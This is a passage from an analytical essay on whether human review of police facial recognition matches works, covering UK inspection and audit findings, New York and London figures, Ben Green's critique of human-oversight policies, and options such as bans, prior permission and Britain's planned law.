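Reviewer A makes more correct decisions than Reviewer B but would send four times as many innocent people to investigators. Reviewer B loses 40 good leads. Counting only wrong acceptances would reward reviewers for rejecting every match, while counting only lost leads would reward them for approving every match. The force cannot tell which reviewer is doing the better job from the total override rate, which is 45% for A and 67.5% for B.

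In real cases, police will discover only some of these errors. An alibi may clear a suspect whose match a reviewer accepted, or fingerprints may later identify someone a reviewer had rejected. The records would still help police meet Article 26(5), which requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as defined in Article 79(1), they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

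Investigating officers need a different exercise, built around a case file. They would receive a suspect's name and a phone record or timecard that contradicts the identification, then decide what to do next. Half could read that the name came from facial recognition and half that it came from an anonymous caller, with both leads described as equally reliable. If officers dismissed the same alibi more often when the name came from software, that would be evidence of automation bias; if they dismissed it equally often, the problem would be poor investigation in general.

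Research supports parts of this standard, including difficult tests, feedback and careful selection. But there is little or no direct evidence from police work on whether regular testing reduces wrongful arrests, whether written reasons make officers more careful or merely better at justifying themselves, or whether protection from blame leads them to reject more false matches. A force could begin to find out by introducing the standard in some units first and comparing how often officers in those units and the remaining units wrongly accept or override matches.

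## Whether human review works in police practice

After laboratory tests found bias in the Police National Database's algorithm, the British government relied on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The Home Office nevertheless asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to carry out an inspection with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators had not known they needed to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

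### What the police inspectors found

HMICFRS inspected retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. British police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Someone therefore had to decide in about 216,000 searches whether the software had found the right person.

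That percentage is surprisingly high. Before police chiefs briefly raised the database's threshold in 2024, 56% of searches produced a potential match. Police may now be using a lower threshold or better pictures, or counting differently. A higher percentage gives reviewers more work but doesn't mean that the software finds more offenders.

Bot Mutiny, a website that relayed The Guardian's account of the inspection, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). Some also made too few enquiries to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately.

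Only part of this is clearly automation bias. An investigator who has never heard the rule needs someone to explain it. One who knows the rule but skips the enquiries may be trusting the software too much, or may have too heavy a caseload to make them.

"A small number of cases" is also hard to interpret without a rate. At a hypothetical rate of one in every thousand searches that returned a match, officers would have relied too heavily on the results in more than 200 cases a year. Inspectors may also have missed some cases, because they can't identify a bad decision from a file if officers didn't record the search. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without knowing why, and CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings.

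The inspectors did not oppose the technology, and Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed their recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that a council spokesperson had earlier encouraged officers to "use every tool at their disposal", including retrospective searches, where they had reasonable lines of inquiry. The weak checks will matter more if officers run more searches.

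### Audits by the Information Commissioner and in New York

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces in England and Wales. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the ICO's August 2026 report, which called for lawful, proportionate and accountable use of facial recognition. Forces complied better in live than in retrospective recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, but the ICO still wanted significant improvements. Publicity may explain some of the difference, since campaigners and journalists can watch live cameras in the street more easily than a detective searching a database at a desk.

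These audits are only indirect evidence about human review because they test compliance with data protection law. A force could have a responsible senior officer, a training record and a complete log for every search, yet still employ reviewers who accept lookalikes as matches.

One of the forces, Essex Police, paused its live deployments before the audit because it had identified potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Such a pause is also human oversight, but it covers the whole system instead of a single match and doesn't require anyone to be good at comparing faces.

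In New York, an official investigation examined whether police followed their own rules. In a 2025 letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate and to include the results in the next annual audit. The city's Department of Investigation, which includes the inspector general, later made 17 recommendations, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026).

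The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and nearly 9,000 of them, about a third, went ahead without a supervisor's review. That review is in addition to the analyst's own comparison, so an analyst may still have compared the faces in these cases. But so many missing reviews are hard to blame on a few careless people.

Investigators had also searched with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins, against department policy. If a still is too poor to search with and an officer instead uses a picture of an actor who seems to resemble the thief, the search returns people who look like the actor. A reviewer could then carefully compare those people with the wrong face. A supervisor can notice this by looking at the probe image, even without being good at matching faces.

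### Live alerts, checked on the spot

An early study of live facial recognition was discouraging, even though live use ought to suit human review better because the officer can look at the actual person and ask for identification. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six trial deployments in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 42 alerts.

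Police staff rejected 16 of the alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of the people flagged in the accepted alerts in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The system had correctly matched eight of those stopped to the watchlist and misidentified the other 14.

Review did some good, because without it police might have tried to stop all 42. But staff accepted at least 14 false alerts, so even if all 16 rejections were right, they caught at most 53% of the false alerts (16 of 30). Fussey and Murray also described a presumption in favour of intervening, where officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone before properly judging it.

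Recent results look far better. London police counted ten false alerts among 2,077 in 2024–25. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, officers monitored the cameras remotely while colleagues in the street made the stops. Police scanned almost half a million people and reported "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that nobody outside the force could verify this, because police had not released the full evaluation. Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months and reported 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) explains that a person reviewed each of the Australian alerts.

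Most of this improvement probably comes from better software. The London figures don't show that reviewers have become better at spotting mistakes, because an officer who approved all 2,077 alerts without looking would have been right 99.5% of the time.

### How to read a false-alert figure

The same errors can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Nine incorrect alerts among 1.38 million faces is a rate of about 0.0007%, or one in 153,000, which is the risk to a passer-by. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. If each of the 122 arrests followed a separate correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, that share was 9 out of 131, or 6.9%. Any further correct alerts would lower it. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how police calculated their error rate.

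Someone also has to establish that an alert was false. In the 2018–19 trials, nobody verified the identity of 20 of the 42 people, because staff had rejected the alert or officers lost the person in the crowd. A force that counts only confirmed false alerts will report fewer errors than one that also counts every doubtful alert.

A low number of false alerts does not show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. It also does not show whether officers had good reason to put someone on the watchlist, because an alert counts as correct if the face matches, even when the person should not be on the list.

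The figures also leave out what happened to the people wrongly identified. An officer may dismiss a false alert at a glance or hold the person for half an hour while checking fingerprints, and either case counts as one false alert. Police would have to publish how many false alerts officers rejected before stopping anyone, and how long the stops from the other false alerts lasted, before anyone could judge human review.

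Another omission concerns whom officers choose to scan in officer-initiated recognition, where an officer photographs a particular person and searches for a match. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minority people were 24% of those South Wales Police selected for these checks in 2025, but about 7% of the population. The comparison is crude because the people officers meet at work may differ from the general population. But even perfect software would not remove any bias in whom officers choose.

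No comparable statistics exist for retrospective searches. When police stop the wrong person after a live alert, an identity card may reveal the mistake within minutes, but after a CCTV search the mistake may emerge months later or never. Errors are therefore harder to count in retrospective searches, where compliance is also weaker.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that such failures are to be expected. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies, all of which depend on a person noticing when the algorithm is wrong. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

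Green first argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's quality poorly. Requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't help if nobody knows how to make people capable of it.

His second claim is that when governments rely on oversight anyway, a flawed tool becomes acceptable because a person will check it, so neither the agency nor the vendor has to show that the tool works well enough. If the tool then causes harm, the official who failed to catch the error is blamed. The policy can therefore make the public less safe than having no policy, because the agency might not have been able to adopt the tool without the promise of a human check.

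The British response to the biased algorithm fits this pattern closely. Police kept using the software and pointed to the manual checks. The inspectors then found that some investigators did not know the checks were necessary and that the bias remained. But the government also bought a replacement algorithm, published the test results and asked for the inspection, so the promise of human review did not end its efforts to fix the software.

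Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that case. For face searches, police would have to test reviewers on lookalikes from a large gallery before the first real search.

### Does the criticism go too far?

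Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad for facial recognition. Much of the research he relies on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't directly see that a risk score is wrong, but someone reviewing a facial recognition match can compare the two faces. In the 2026 American experiment, untrained volunteers rejected 79% of even the highest-scoring false matches.

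Police reviewers also discard many possible matches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 Scottish searches, a rate of 2%, including searches of a database of child abuse images. If British searches as a whole produced leads at that rate, about 97 of every 100 searches that returned a possible match would go no further. The comparison is rough because the databases and pictures differ, and nobody knows how many of the discarded matches were correct. Still, the low rate suggests that reviewers do not simply approve whatever the software returns.

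A fair reply to Green is that people can reject most false matches but make the most mistakes with the closest lookalikes. So human review is worth having, but it can't justify using an algorithm that produces many close lookalikes or arresting someone based on facial resemblance.

A second reply is that the inspectors mostly found people not doing the check, which training and discipline can correct. Investigators can learn in minutes that a match is only intelligence, whereas nobody has found a quick way to make people good at matching faces. This reply has some merit, but the Home Office had already reissued guidance and reminded users of the manual checks after learning of the bias. Fussey, who now works at the University of Southampton and has advised police on facial recognition, said that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the inspectors gave examples of investigators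 who took the computer's suggestions at face value. There is little reason to expect another reminder to work unless it is very different from the last one.

Police also point to the crimes they solve. Live facial recognition in London led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than a quarter involved offences against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. The courts were looking for 549 of the people arrested. These are real benefits, although not every arrest leads to a conviction, and police would have found some of these people anyway.

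The arrest figures are also modest evidence that officers exercise judgment. London police recorded 2,067 correct alerts that year, more than twice the number of arrests, so officers did not automatically make an arrest after each alert. But deciding not to arrest a correctly identified person is a different skill from noticing a wrong identification.

The Metropolitan Police have since won a court case over their live facial recognition policy. The court found that the policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The ruling is an important answer to the claim that the policy is unlawful, but it doesn't address Green's complaint that a well-written policy can coexist with poor checking. It also doesn't concern retrospective searches.

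### Bans, serious crimes and prior permission

If human review isn't a sufficient safeguard, lawmakers can reduce the number of matches that need it. In its response to the British government's consultation, Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, argues that the first step should always be to ask whether police should use the technology at all or whether something less intrusive would do. It calls for a ban on technologies whose harms are too grave.

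Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, opposes bans and moratoria on police facial recognition. He argues that they would take away an effective tool and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to regulate it well. He cites two independent audits for bias and more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year. He compares the critics with earlier opponents of CCTV, which most people now accept.

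Police could test their reviewers with known lookalikes without putting anyone under suspicion, much as the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithms with volunteers. Some problems, such as investigators misunderstanding a match, emerge only in real cases. A small pilot with full records would reveal these problems and provide better evidence than hundreds of thousands of searches that police log badly.

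A ban is the only option that removes every false match, but it also removes every correct one. The alternatives act at different points.

| | False matches overall | A person already falsely matched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | None | Does not arise | All leads lost |
| **Serious crimes only** | Fewer, because police search less | No better protected | Lesser crimes go unsolved |
| **Permission before each search** | Fewer, if the authority rejects poor pictures | No better protected | Staff time and delay |
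| **Permission before an arrest** | Unchanged | An outsider examines the evidence | Delay in some urgent cases |

Limiting searches to serious crimes makes sense because the benefit is then more likely to justify the intrusion. A false match for shoplifting can put an innocent person in a cell overnight over a small theft. But armed officers may go to an innocent person's home after a false match for murder, so the limit works best with stricter rules on corroboration.

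Requiring prior permission for every search would be expensive. At ten minutes each, Britain's 291,341 searches would take about 48,600 hours to approve, roughly the working year of 30 people. The approving authority would see the probe image and the reason for the search but not the match, which wouldn't exist yet. It could stop a detective from searching with a celebrity's photograph or an image too blurred to use, but it could not protect an innocent person who looks like the suspect from being wrongly matched.

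The same effort would do more good after the search. An outside authority that reviewed only the matches likely to lead to an arrest would have fewer cases and more information to examine in each, including the reviewers' reasons and any alibi. American judges do something similar when they review warrant applications, but those cases also show the idea's weakness, which is that the authority sees only what police choose to disclose.

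### Britain's planned law

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the British government announced plans for a law to govern police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the plans, which follow a public consultation and a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The framework would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

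The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the bill would cover policing and a few safeguarding purposes in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code.

The inspectors support legislation. They found no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology and said its absence makes it harder for forces to understand the lawful basis for their searches and the safeguards the public needs. Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors of constabulary, said forces must be able to show that "decisions are still subject to human judgment". The inspection suggests that a law would have to define what that judgment consists of, because officers already had a rule against treating matches as evidence.

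William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also welcomed the plans. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he praised the promise of an oversight body with compliance powers. He said he had seen forces run live deployments in different ways, and that national standards could correct this.

He also said the government had not settled which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which in a code of practice, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, or whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The choice between Act and code matters for human review because Parliament would have to vote to weaken a two-person check written into the Act, while a minister might be able to change a code more easily.

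Webster also wants to know who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. Police forces seem poorly equipped to decide this alone. Earlier in 2026 he warned that some were buying biometric and AI tools without fully understanding them, and said he had spoken directly to such forces or learned of them, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). If the new body takes on the task, it could require forces, before they buy or upgrade a system, to measure how often their reviewers accept false matches. That would come close to the evidence Green wants, although police would already have been making retrospective searches for years.
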